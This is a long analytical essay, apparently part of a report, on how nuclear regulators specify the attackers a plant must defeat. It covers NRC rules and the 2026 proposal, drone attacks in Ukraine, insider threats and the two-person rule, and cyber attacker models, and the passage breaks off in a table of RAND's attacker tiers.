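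The court decided only that the NRC was allowed to set the limit where it did. Judges reviewing an American agency's rule ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. They may not replace the agency's judgement with their own, so the court could not decide whether the limit was the best one or write the missing criteria for the private-force test.

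### Where else the limit could lie

The best argument for the American approach is that some defences make no sense for individual plants to provide. A national air force can move its aircraft to where the danger is, whereas sixty companies defending their own plants would need a missile battery at every site and would occasionally fire at an airliner by mistake. The government also protects dams, chemical works and crowded stadiums. When it forces operators to spend money on defending against unlikely attacks, electricity customers pay, and they might be safer if the money were spent elsewhere.

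But a company that saves money on guards keeps the saving, while people who live downwind bear most of the added risk. A limit based on what the company can reasonably do will tend to require it to defeat a weaker attacker than a limit based on what the public could suffer. Dividing responsibility also works only if the government has a force that can stop the attacks it has taken responsibility for and reach the plant in time. The NRC inspects the operator's security but has no authority to inspect the air force's part in defending the plant.

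In his *Securing the Bomb* reports, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, proposed a minimum standard for every country that holds nuclear weapons or the material to make them. Each country would protect them against at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-trained outsiders who can operate as more than one team, and the insider and outsiders working together. Bunn argues that every country should meet this minimum because thieves can look for the weakest site anywhere in the world, and a bomb made from what they steal could go off in any city. Countries that face worse threats would have to do more.

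An attack in South Africa in November 2007 supports his choice of minimum. Two armed groups attacked the Pelindaba nuclear site, which stored weapon-usable uranium, from different sides on the same night. One group got through an electrified fence, reached an emergency control room and shot a man there, then left without taking any uranium. South Africa had no prominent terrorist threat at the time, so an analyst who considered only known local groups might easily have left such an attack out of the DBT. Still, an international minimum would be hard to enforce, because other countries could not readily check a government's confidential DBT.

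The same disagreement exists within the United States. Lara Kirkham and Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (2013) that all sites where an attack could be catastrophic should meet a uniform standard, based on the strongest credible attack. They objected that commercial plants had to meet a lower standard than the government's weapons sites. The difference makes some sense for theft, because nobody can make a bomb from ordinary power-reactor fuel without a large processing plant. It is harder to justify for sabotage, because the harm from a release of radiation does not depend on who owns the reactor. If private companies could not meet the higher standard, the government could pay for the extra protection or provide the guards itself. Several commenters on the 2007 rule wanted federal guards, but the NRC treated this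 as outside the scope of a rule about attackers.

### Who deals with stronger attacks

For attacks beyond the DBT, American plants rely on other people to stop the attackers and on their own equipment to limit the damage. The federal government is responsible for stopping attacks by aircraft, using airport screening, locked cockpits and, at the last moment, fighter jets. In a ground attack, police and federal agents would reinforce the plant's guards under prearranged plans. In March 2006 the NRC brought together the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense and the FBI to talk through an aircraft attack on a plant and confirm each agency's role. Participants in such a discussion can discover that two agencies each expect the other to act, but they can't learn whether a fighter would arrive in time.

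The operator must limit the damage even though the attack is outside the DBT. Section 50.155 of the NRC's regulations requires operators to have guidelines for keeping the fuel cool after an explosion or fire destroys a large part of the plant. For example, the crew might pump water through hoses from a portable pump parked well away from the reactor. The NRC considers this requirement necessary for adequate protection. It is useful because the crew can prepare for the loss of a building without knowing whether an aircraft, a bomb or an accident will cause it.

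Since 2009, another rule has required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant, and to reduce the consequences through the design so that less depends on what the plant's crew do afterwards. NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), published in April, set this requirement to expire a year later unless the agency extends it. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* gives the date as 8 April 2027 and the longest possible extension as five years.

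The NRC argued that the aircraft rule had never been necessary for adequate protection, and that its cost might no longer be justified because better airport security and stronger cockpit doors have made hijacking less likely. Applicants must still consider accidental crashes near the site, and operators must still have their damage guidelines. Two state agencies were among those who objected to the change. Commenters pointed out that the guidelines apply after an aircraft has hit, whereas the design rule could lead designers to place a backup pump on the far side of the building before construction. The NRC conceded that the two rules had "slightly different objectives", and that some operators would find it easier to change plant features related to aircraft impact.

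The objection has merit, because how well damage guidelines work depends on what the crew has left to use. The argument about cockpit doors is also weaker than it looks, because the doors make it harder to force a way into the cockpit but don't stop a pilot who intends to crash. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used such a door to lock the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain.

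### Drones and war

A small drone fits neither half of this arrangement. Almost any group can afford one, so it cannot be classed with missiles and bombers as a weapon that only governments have. But American law treats it as an aircraft, and private guards generally may not shoot it down or jam it. By 2018 Congress had given that power to four federal departments, none of which keeps a team at every nuclear plant. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers two kilometres in 100 seconds, which is too fast for a team to arrive from elsewhere.

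In September 2019 several drones flew over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on two consecutive nights, and nobody publicly identified the pilots. The NRC concluded that year that drones did not expose any serious weakness at American plants. That may well be true of the reactor itself, which sits behind a metre or more of concrete, but a plant also has transformers, fuel tanks and guards in the open. A drone could also show attackers on foot where the guards are. Drones have become much better weapons since 2019, largely because of the war in Ukraine. The NRC's 2026 proposal deals with drones in its reporting rules, under which operators would tell the aviation authority about suspicious activity involving "crewed/uncrewed" aircraft. Those reports would help the authorities find a pattern, but the rules leave open who would stop a drone approaching the plant.

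On 14 February 2025, a drone carrying explosives tore a hole in the steel arch over the wrecked reactor at Chornobyl, in Ukraine. Firefighters spent weeks putting out smouldering material in the arch's lining. Radiation levels outside stayed normal, but the IAEA reported in December 2025 that the structure could no longer reliably confine the radioactive material inside. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

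The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, is a harder case. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022 after a battle in which a projectile set a training building on fire. No DBT requires a power company to defeat an army, so under the usual division of responsibility, defending the plant against this attack was the Ukrainian State's job. Ukraine's armed forces fought but lost control of the area. The company's staff then had to run the plant's six reactors under the orders of the Russian forces.

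Fighting continued around the plant. Drones struck the site in April 2024, and one hit the dome of a reactor building. The plant had no outside power from 23 September to 23 October 2025, its tenth complete loss since the invasion and by far its longest. Diesel generators ran the cooling pumps during that time. The operators had shut down all six reactors long before, so the fuel was giving off much less heat than it would have just after a shutdown.

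Zaporizhzhia shows that an attack can exceed the upper threshold in the older IAEA guide because the State is losing, however carefully it planned. The IAEA stationed inspectors at the plant from September 2022, and in May 2023 its director asked both sides not to attack the plant or fire from it, but he could not make them comply. The diesel generators worked the same way regardless of who had cut the power lines, and equipment like this is the only protection left when nobody can stop the attacker.

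### The 2026 proposal

The NRC's proposal of June 2026 would change how operators must meet the DBT but not the public description of the attackers. It follows President Trump's May 2025 order directing the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and respond to "credible risks". The public comment period closed on 27 July. In February the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 23 November 2026, but by 1 September the planned date was 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses the agency's own schedule. The existing requirements apply until a final rule takes effect.

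The NRC estimates that the whole package would save $561 million over 30 years if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year, or $1.01 billion if they are discounted at 3 percent. Operators and other licence holders would receive more than 99 percent of the savings. Not all of the savings would come from guard forces, because the package also covers access screening, computer security, drug testing and stored fuel. The total is equivalent to about half a million dollars a year for each of the roughly 95 American power reactors. Staffing one guard post day and night takes about five people and could easily cost that much.

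One change would reword the required confidence, c, from "high assurance" of protection to "reasonable assurance". The NRC's justification is that its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice, and that nobody should apply security rules as though they required zero risk. Since the agency never attached a number to either phrase, outsiders cannot show that the change lowers the standard. But the new wording will probably make it easier for an operator to argue that a weakness is tolerable.

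The proposal would also drop the fixed minimum of ten armed responders at each power plant. Operators would work out how many they need to defeat the DBT at their own site. This follows from performance-based regulation, and a new reactor that stays cool for days without pumps might need fewer than ten. But inspectors can easily check a fixed number. Without one, security would depend on whether the operator's analysis is right and whether somebody tests it realistically. The NRC is handing the mock attacks that test guard forces over to the operators, and by 2028 it will only observe them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

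The most disputed provision would let operators rely partly or entirely on the police or other armed forces from outside the plant. Operators would need the commission's approval before relying on them entirely. The NRC expects the new alternatives to suit mostly new types of reactor with security built into the design. Existing plants could keep their present arrangements. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reported that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the whole package by arguing that the current rules reflect past threats and technologies.

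Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, believes the proposed changes are simply meant to save reactor owners money. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argued that police officers have other duties, might arrive late, and lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. He also objected to the recent closure of the NRC office that handled security and to a new limit on radiation releases, which he said would tolerate an accident worse than Three Mile Island. He welcomed stronger protection for some of the more highly enriched fuel that many new reactors would use.

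The NRC's economists do not seem to expect companies to dismiss many guards, since they estimate savings of only half a million dollars per reactor. That estimate could be too low, though, because the police option is voluntary and nobody yet knows how many operators would ask for it. Lyman's point about delay is stronger. In the earlier example, attackers needed eight minutes to get from the fence to a cooling pump. If police needed 25 minutes to arrive, the plant's walls and doors would have to hold the attackers for at least 17 minutes longer. The designer of a new reactor might achieve that with thick concrete and buried equipment, but the owner of a plant built in the 1970s would find it far harder.

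Relying on the police also weakens the argument for limiting the DBT. The NRC justified leaving stronger attacks out of the DBT by saying that a private force could not be expected to defeat them and that public forces would. If public forces are also needed to defeat the DBT, the capabilities of private guards are no longer a good reason to set the limit there. A plant that already counts the local police in its basic defence also cannot count the same officers as reinforcements against a larger attack.

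## Specifying the insider

Guards, police and fences protect a plant from people who have to break in. An insider has a badge and walks through the gate, so the outer barriers neither detect nor delay them. In the earlier example, outside attackers needed eight minutes to reach a cooling pump, but a maintenance technician may already be beside it with tools and a valid work order.

An outside team also has to do everything in one attack, whereas an insider can carry out steps months apart and wait in between to see whether anyone has noticed. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) therefore notes that a path or timeline may not apply to insiders at all. A designer learns very little about insiders from a DBT that lists rifles, explosives and entry points, so insiders need a separate description.

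### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA names three advantages that insiders have over outsiders. Access is permission to enter areas or to use equipment, information and computer systems, sometimes remotely. Authority is the power to carry out operations or give orders to other employees. Knowledge can range from a rough idea of the site to an expert understanding of its safety and security systems. With these advantages, an insider can pick the weakest target and the best time to act, such as during a maintenance shutdown.

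An insider may need only one advantage. Even a manager at head office who rarely visits the plant could issue a false delivery order for nuclear material. Several people can also combine their advantages. In Kestria, the separatist who used to work at the plant lost his access when his contract ended but kept his knowledge, and his friends on the staff still have access.

Potential insiders include employees at every level, and the IAEA also counts contractors, equipment suppliers, firefighters and the regulator's inspectors.

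### Four kinds of insider

The IAEA also sorts insiders by what they are willing to do.

| Type | What they do | What is likely to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Help an attacker without knowing it, for example by clicking a link in a false email | Nothing they are aware of, so the operator has to stop the attacker who is using them |
| Passive | Give information and nothing else | A high chance that someone will identify them |
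| Active, non-violent | Use stealth or deceit, for example by ignoring an alarm or opening a door | A challenge from a colleague, or a high chance that someone will identify them |
| Active, violent | Also use force against staff | Armed guards, as with an outsider |

These types determine what counts as a successful defence. To neutralise a violent insider, guards must stop the attack permanently. A non-violent insider counts as neutralised once somebody has identified them, because the IAEA expects such a person to risk detection but not identification. An evaluator who assumes non-violence can therefore count it as a success when a colleague asks the technician what they are doing. This assumption limits the insider's intent, and limits on intent have the weakest support. The IAEA also warns that a non-violent insider may turn violent.

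### What the specification must decide

A usable description of the insider threat has to specify how many insiders there are, which jobs they hold, whether they work together, and how long they may prepare. The public American text specifies none of these, although the eCFR gives examples of active help, such as disabling alarms or joining a violent attack.

Kestria's table includes one employee who opens a door for the armed group, but no employee who acts alone. Suppose the authority adds this entry: "Two people, one of them a maintenance supervisor, working together without violence and preparing for up to six months." Each part of the entry would change what the operator must build.

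An operator can protect a task from one insider by requiring a second person to be there, but it can't rely on that if there are two insiders. Many nuclear security systems nevertheless plan for only one, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), which draws lessons from cases in nuclear plants, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. In a survey Bunn helped run, most nuclear security experts called a single insider a highly credible threat, and none said the same of several insiders working together.

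The insider's job matters because it determines their access and authority. Guards are a difficult case because a plant that adds guards also adds people with weapons and detailed knowledge of its defences. In one database of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards were responsible for 41 percent of the thefts.

Collusion makes the analysis much larger. A plant with 600 workers has 600 × 599 / 2 = 179,700 possible pairs. Grouping the workers into 20 types of job reduces this to 210 combinations, but each still needs its own scenarios. The IAEA concedes that covering enough scenarios is difficult, and suggests that operators instead evaluate the measures that hinder collusion.

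Preparation time can work for or against the insider. If a check has probability p of noticing each suspicious act, and its successes are independent, an insider gets through k acts unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)^k.

If each act has a 5 percent chance of being detected, an insider has about a 36 percent chance of completing 20 acts undetected. But if a thief takes amounts too small for the instruments to measure, the chance of detection is zero each time, and repeating the theft adds no risk.

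### Vetting and observation

American operators vet people before letting them into a plant unescorted. The checks described on the NRC's *access authorization* page include criminal, credit, military and education records, interviews with references, drug and alcohol tests, and a psychological screening. Afterwards, a trained supervisor watches for changes in behaviour. The IAEA recommends repeating the checks during employment, more often for network administrators than for human resources staff.

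Vetting can identify disloyal people only if their past contains signs that a check can find. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted employee who had worked there for many years. Bunn and Sagan report that many insiders at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry showed no sign of untrustworthiness until long after they were hired.

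Observation works only if people who turn disloyal change visibly and somebody reports it. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access, but not to the vital areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

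Warning signs seem to be common. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97 percent of whom had worried colleagues or supervisors beforehand. But most employees who worry their colleagues could still be loyal. Suppose one of a plant's 1,000 workers is disloyal, and 5 percent of the loyal ones also behave in worrying ways at some point. Managers would then hear about one disloyal worker and roughly 50 loyal ones.

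A plant can talk to 51 people, but treating them all as suspects could increase the risk of an attack. In the same study, 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend complaint procedures that get results and action against bullying managers, both of which cost little.

### Dividing up access

Compartmentalisation means dividing the plant so that no single insider has enough access, authority or knowledge to finish a malicious act. The IAEA applies it to areas, duties, working hours and information. For example, a technician might be able to enter a pump room only during their own shift. The technique does not require anyone to judge the technician's character.

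Specifying an insider by their access assumes that the real limits on that access match the ones on paper. But people prop doors open, and badges keep working after their holders change jobs. The limits are especially weak in an emergency, when a plant has to let people move quickly, and the IAEA warns that an insider might fake one for that reason.

Dividing information also keeps facts from the people who look for insiders. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an American army major, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. Two offices of the FBI-led counter-terrorism task force had known about his emails to a suspected terrorist, but neither was monitoring them because each thought the other was.

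### The two-person rule

For the most sensitive work, operators can require two people to be present. The IAEA wants both to be authorised and technically qualified, with an unobstructed view of each other and of the material. Each must be able to recognise a wrong action and report it in time.

The two-person rule gets its strength from multiplying probabilities. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen worker is disloyal. If loyalties are independent and the plant pairs workers at random, the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is q². If q is one in 1,000, q² is one in a million.

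Recruitment changes the result drastically. Let s be the chance that a disloyal worker wins over a loyal partner. Then

P(both disloyal) = q² + 2q(1 − q)s.

If s is one in twenty, the answer is about one pair in 10,000, 100 times the original figure. Recruitment matters more than coincidence once s exceeds roughly one in 2,000. Nobody knows s for a nuclear plant, but a value that low would be hard to defend for people who work night shifts together for years.

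Letting workers choose their partners is risky even if no insider recruits another. If one worker in 1,000 is disloyal, a plant with 600 workers has about a 12 percent chance of employing at least two disloyal workers. Random rotas will rarely put them together, but if they find each other and can choose their own shifts, the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

An outsider can also coerce both members of a pair at once. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The robbers took both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one manager with being a willing accomplice, but he was acquitted. Even if the chance of an outsider coercing both people is only one in 100,000, that is ten times the one-in-a-million chance that both are independently disloyal. Safety engineers call this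 a common-cause failure, and two copies of one AI system would be extremely vulnerable to it.

The two-person rule probably fails most often because an honest partner doesn't notice a wrong action. Suppose that an honest partner notices nine wrong actions in ten. About two pairs in 1,000 contain one disloyal person, and the honest partner misses the wrong action in a tenth of those. The rule then fails for one pair in 5,000, which is 200 times as often as it would fail because both partners were independently disloyal. The IAEA warns that friends become complacent and advises managers to rotate the pairs. Rotation also gives a disloyal worker less time to recruit each partner.

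Evidence from other crimes suggests that accomplices find each other. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes. That is far more than coincidence would produce if disloyalty were as rare as one in 1,000, though it is not an estimate of s, since people with accomplices may attempt more crimes or succeed more often. In 1998 a group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb, from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons sites.

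### Koeberg and Doel

The most dramatic public case of insider sabotage took place in 1982 at Koeberg, a South African nuclear plant that had not yet begun operating. Rodney Wilkinson, a white South African working with the anti-apartheid African National Congress, set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor vessel. Bunn and Sagan think he did not mean to spread radioactivity. The attack combined an outside organisation's cause with an insider's access, so a DBT that treats outsiders and insiders separately would not describe it properly.

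On 5 August 2014, somebody drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4 in Belgium. The turbine seized and the reactor shut down automatically. According to World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine*, the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the Belgian regulator said the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public. The reactor restarted on 19 December. The Belgian broadcaster BRF puts the cost of repairs and lost output at nearly €140 million.

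Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. They could not identify the person because there were no cameras in the relevant places and the operator had not properly matched each badge to its holder's job, which left too many suspects. The judicial investigation closed after more than seven years without charges.

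The motive is unknown too. A book by Alex Polfliet, a Flemish energy expert, points out that two employees had left in 2012 to join Islamic State in Syria, and that the plant dismissed several people over security concerns after the sabotage. BRF calls this worrying but not proof. Nobody has claimed responsibility, and the saboteur could just as well have been a resentful employee.

The saboteur at Doel behaved much as the IAEA expects of a non-violent insider, accepting that the plant would detect the damage but avoiding identification. By the IAEA's definition, the plant never neutralised this person. The operator introduced a two-person rule for strategic areas only after the sabotage. According to Electrabel's own account, *Doel 4*, the company also installed many more cameras, put extra locks on major equipment and closed some areas to staff. These measures limit access and make identification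 more likely, whatever the saboteur's motive.

An NRC study counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 American reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. In 2012 somebody apparently tampered with an emergency diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California while the plant was shut down. Such damage is worrying because it may go unnoticed until the generator has to start.

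### Why organisations underrate insiders

Bunn and Sagan argue that the organisations with the most to protect are often the worst at suspecting their own people. Casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees will steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear plants regard their staff as a carefully chosen elite. Their managers praise employees' loyalty to keep morale high, and may come to believe that only other organisations have disloyal staff. They also tend to trust people they like.

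In June 1984 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. The government expected an attempt to assassinate her in response, and reorganised her security to stop an attack from outside. When officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, she refused because it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of her Sikh guards killed her that October.

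Incentives matter as well as beliefs. Hasan's superiors had heard him defend suicide bombers, but they gave him good reviews because removing an officer took a great deal of work and he was about to move to another base. Organisations also learn little from one another. Reactor operators routinely share reports of safety incidents, but in 2014 Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security.

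They also criticise the IAEA's emphasis on malice. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina plant in Lithuania to show that it needed better security, hoping for a reward. The 2020 guide includes unwitting insiders, but Savchuk would have known what he was doing. A DBT that defines insiders by their hostility could leave him out, although his virus might have done as much harm as a hostile insider's.

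The evidence for all this is a set of failures that Bunn and Sagan chose because they were instructive, so it cannot show how often insiders attack or how many plots good vetting has prevented. They call it telling that two of the cases they had picked to make other points turned out to be conspiracies. This is weak evidence of how common conspiracies are, because spectacular crimes often need several people and are the ones writers remember.

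A few cases can still disprove a general assumption. The Northern Bank robbery shows that requiring two trusted managers does not always protect a vault, and the Smirnov case shows that long service does not prove loyalty. A clean record is weaker evidence than managers may think. If a country has run ten plants for 30 years without a single case of collusion, the true rate could still be as high as one case per 100 plant-years, at 95 percent confidence. That limit also assumes that no collusion went undetected.

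### The access-screening changes proposed in 2026

The NRC's 2026 proposal, which is not yet final, would relax several checks on American plant workers. Operators would still check a worker's credit history before granting access but would no longer have to repeat the check. The NRC cites operating experience, but no figures, to argue that repeat checks add little and that criminal records and behavioural observation are better at revealing problems. Yet the IAEA lists debt among the pressures that can lead an employee to become a threat, and a criminal record appears only after the employee has done something wrong.

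Supervisors who see a worker often enough to have an informed opinion would no longer have to write an annual review. The change is reasonable in that daily contact reveals more than a form does, but it relies more heavily on people speaking up without being asked, which did not happen in Mobley's case.

Operators could also join a government monitoring service, such as one run by the FBI that automatically reports new criminal activity by enrolled workers. Those that joined would have to update criminal histories every ten years instead of every five, and re-approve the list of people allowed into vital areas every six months instead of every 31 days. Immediate alerts are clearly better than a criminal history check every five years, but they don't replace reviews of the access list. Those reviews remove people who no longer need access for their work, and a manager would not learn from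 an FBI alert that a technician has changed jobs.

The rate of random drug testing would fall from 50 percent a year to 25 percent for most of a plant's own employees. The NRC bases this on about 35 years of results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees. Reactor operators, security staff and some supervisors would stay at 50 percent. Another change would allow saliva tests, which are harder to cheat because staff can watch a worker give the sample. Attempts to cheat account for 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year.

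New plants would need the full screening programme just before they load fuel into the reactor, rather than before fuel enters the protected area, as they do now. Until fuel loading, sites would keep their simpler construction-phase checks. The NRC reasons that unused fuel is no more dangerous in storage on the site than it was on the road. That argument is sound for the fuel, but an insider can also attack the reactor itself before it has ever run, as happened at Koeberg, and could use the construction period to prepare an attack for years later.

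Plants would get the largest exemption if they could show that no attacker within the DBT could cause a serious release, even without guards or action by the crew. They could skip psychological assessments and give staff only brief advice on reporting odd behaviour. The NRC considers this proportionate because people could do less harm at such a plant. Whether that is true depends on which insiders the analysis assumed, since a design that withstands one technician for one shift might not withstand two with a year to prepare.

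## Specifying the cyber attacker

A cyber attacker needs neither weapons nor a site pass. The American DBT has separate clauses on armed attackers' training, inside help, weapons, equipment and vehicles, but all the eCFR text has on the cyber attacker is the words "A cyber attack". Unlike the clauses on vehicle bombs, this one does not mention coordination with an armed assault, although disabling alarms at the right moment could help attackers on foot as much as a truck bomb would.

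Part of the specification is not public. *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft of the NRC's current guide for operators, mentions two orders with confidential contents. In February 2002 the NRC told operators to deal with certain weaknesses in their computer networks, including access by modem. In April 2003 it required them to address additional characteristics of cyber attacks. Outsiders cannot tell how well these requirements have kept up with cyber attacks since then.

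### Why an armed attacker is a poor model

The number of attackers matters in a gunfight because ten people need roughly ten times as many rifles, recruits and seats as one. Software attacks don't scale this way, because one person can copy a program for free and run it against a thousand computers. Kestria's authority guessed that there were three remote intruders, but a better count would hardly have helped, since three people with a good tool are more dangerous than thirty without one.

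Listing a cyber attacker's weapons is no easier. A rifle's range is public knowledge, but a cyber attacker's most useful weapon may be a software flaw that nobody else has found, so an authority cannot list it.

Preparation for a cyber attack is also harder to detect. An armed group has to buy weapons, recruit members and rehearse, and an informer or a customs officer may notice any of this. A programmer can practise on equipment at home. A programmer can also usually try again after a failed attack, which armed attackers rarely can because they tend to be killed or imprisoned.

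Distance and travel time also matter much less. In the earlier example, the guards could win because the attackers needed eight minutes to get from the fence to the pump, but a command crosses a network in a fraction of a second. An intruder may also spend months in a system before giving that command, so the defenders may have a lot of time or none, depending on whether they notice the intruder.

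Finally, one flaw may affect many plants. Suppose that 30 plants each have an independent 1 percent chance of falling to an armed attack in a given year. The chance that five or more fall in the same year is about one in 86,000. Suppose instead that all 30 use the same controller, and that there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds a flaw in it that works everywhere. Each plant is as likely to fall as before, but the chance that all 30 fall together is one in 100. Real plants differ in how they connect and configure their equipment, so a single method would probably not work at all of them. Still, a DBT applies to one plant at a time, so it does not account for this risk. Sending reinforcements, the usual response to a stronger attack, also works badly when 30 plants need them at once.

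### Lists of controls

The United States handles the problem mainly by specifying the defence. The 2009 cyber rule, eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires operators to protect the computers that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any support systems that could harm those functions. Operators must keep confidential data secret and prevent tampering and disruption, against attacks "up to and including the design basis threat". Confidential documents specify how large a truck bomb that phrase covers, but the public text gives no way to measure a cyber attack.

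Regulatory Guide 5.71, the NRC's guide to the rule, explains how operators comply. An operator first identifies its critical digital assets, the devices whose compromise could harm the protected functions. It then separates them from less trusted networks and applies a list of security controls, such as login restrictions, staff training, and checks on software changes. The NRC adapted the list from two catalogues by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, starting from the controls meant for systems where a failure would do the most harm. The NRC argues that the catalogues address well-understood threats and went through peer review and industry comment.

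The list has 147 controls, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (June 2026). The nuclear industry's trade association has its own version, which the NRC accepts. Of the 55 operating plants, 54 based their plans on the trade association's version and one used the NRC's guide.

A DBT requires protection that defeats every attacker in the set A, whereas a list of controls requires certain features, which an inspector can check for without knowing anything about A. The NRC calls its cyber rule performance-based because an operator may propose other ways to meet it. But when nearly every plant works from the same template, the result is close to prescriptive regulation.

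An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to estimate how many attackers there are. A control that stops staff from plugging unknown drives into a reactor's computers works against both a teenager and an intelligence service. But as with other prescriptive rules, the operator cannot tell from a completed list which attackers it would defeat.

Even deciding whether a plant has a control can be difficult. The NRC Office of the Inspector General counted 339 deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, or about six per plant over two rounds of inspections. They involved 73 controls, half of the list. The NRC made more findings about cyber security than about any other part of security. Some operators blamed unclear guidance and inspectors who interpreted the same control differently. The auditors partly agreed, since the guidance does not specify how far an operator must take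 each control or how to judge whether it works.

The auditors nevertheless called the inspection programme robust and able to adapt to new threats. They used "robust" to mean that it had qualified inspectors, efficient procedures and enough resources. They did not test whether a plant that passed inspection would stop an attacker. Their evidence on adaptability was mixed. Inspectors averaged about three years of experience, and eight of the 24 had less than one. The NRC's contract with outside specialists included quarterly training on subjects such as digital forensics, but the agency had never requested it because of scheduling problems.

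### Grading by consequence

IAEA guidance also starts from the equipment, but it sets different levels of protection. In the agency's standard example, a plant sorts its computers into five levels according to how much harm could result if they were compromised. A system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency belongs in the strictest level, and no data may flow into it from less protected systems. Office computers belong in the loosest. An operator can use the levels to decide where to spend its money without knowing who will attack.

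The American industry has long wanted the rule to distinguish more sharply between serious and minor consequences. In 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that the rule also covered equipment outside the reactor's own systems, such as parts of the turbine hall, if it had a connection to radiological safety. In 2014 the industry's trade association petitioned the agency to concentrate on digital assets that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC denied the petition in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*.

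A similar idea has since become law for some new plants. Under eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, operators licensed under new reactor rules may choose to match their protection to the possible consequences of an attack. They must protect systems that prevent a release above a stated radiation dose outside the plant, and systems that the plant's physical security depends on. Some engineers go further and try to design equipment so that no command can cause the worst damage. But the new rule still covers only attacks "up to and including" the DBT, so it lacks the same scale.

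### Tiers of attackers

Several researchers have tried to supply a scale of attacker capability. *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities* (Li, Rowland and Hewes) ranks attackers by what they know. All attackers know ordinary computing. Those at the second level also understand industrial control systems, the specialised computers that run pumps and valves. Those at the third level also understand the particular plant, including its normal temperatures and pressures, its control logic, and what the crew see on their screens.

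The model links these levels to four results of an attack on control equipment. From best to worst in the IAEA's ranking, the equipment may work normally, fail, behave oddly in a way the crew can see, or change without anyone noticing. Hidden changes are the worst because the crew have no reason to step in. The ratings below are for equipment with no protection.

| What the attacker knows | No effect | Failure | Visible odd behaviour | Hidden change |
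|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing | Often | Most often | Less often | Rarely |
| Also industrial control | Less often | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Also the plant's process | Rarely | Often | Often | Most often |

An attacker who knows only ordinary computing could flood a network with traffic until the crew lost contact with a controller. One who knows control systems could forge a command to stop the controller. Only an attacker who knows the plant's physical process could send the crew false readings convincing enough to mislead them.

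The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they let a test team plan an exercise against a specific attacker, such as one at the third level, rather than against "a cyber attack" in general. Defenders can also use the levels to decide what to monitor. Traffic records may reveal the flood, but to notice false readings a plant has to check whether its temperatures and pressures are physically consistent with each other.

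Li and colleagues assume that second-level attackers cannot cause an unacceptable release of radiation, because they don't understand the plant well enough to get around its safety features. This assumption seems reasonable for a deliberate attack by computer alone. It is much less reassuring if the attackers have armed partners, since first-level skills might be enough to disable cameras while the partners climb the fence.

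The model was partly a response to an older eight-level scale based largely on attackers' commitment and resources. The researchers objected that ready-made tools let people with few skills or resources carry out attacks that used to require many. Their example was CRASHOVERRIDE, malicious software built to disrupt electricity grids. A security company reported in 2017 that others could adapt it to new grids and even new industries, though its makers had not shown that they understood any other industrial process. The researchers concluded that this lack of understanding was the remaining barrier.

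RAND, an American research organisation, again defined attackers by their resources in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on the theft of advanced AI systems from the companies that develop them. The report defines five "operational capacity" tiers by the approximate effort put into one attack.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | One | Weeks | $10,000 |
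| 3 | Ten | Months | $1 million |
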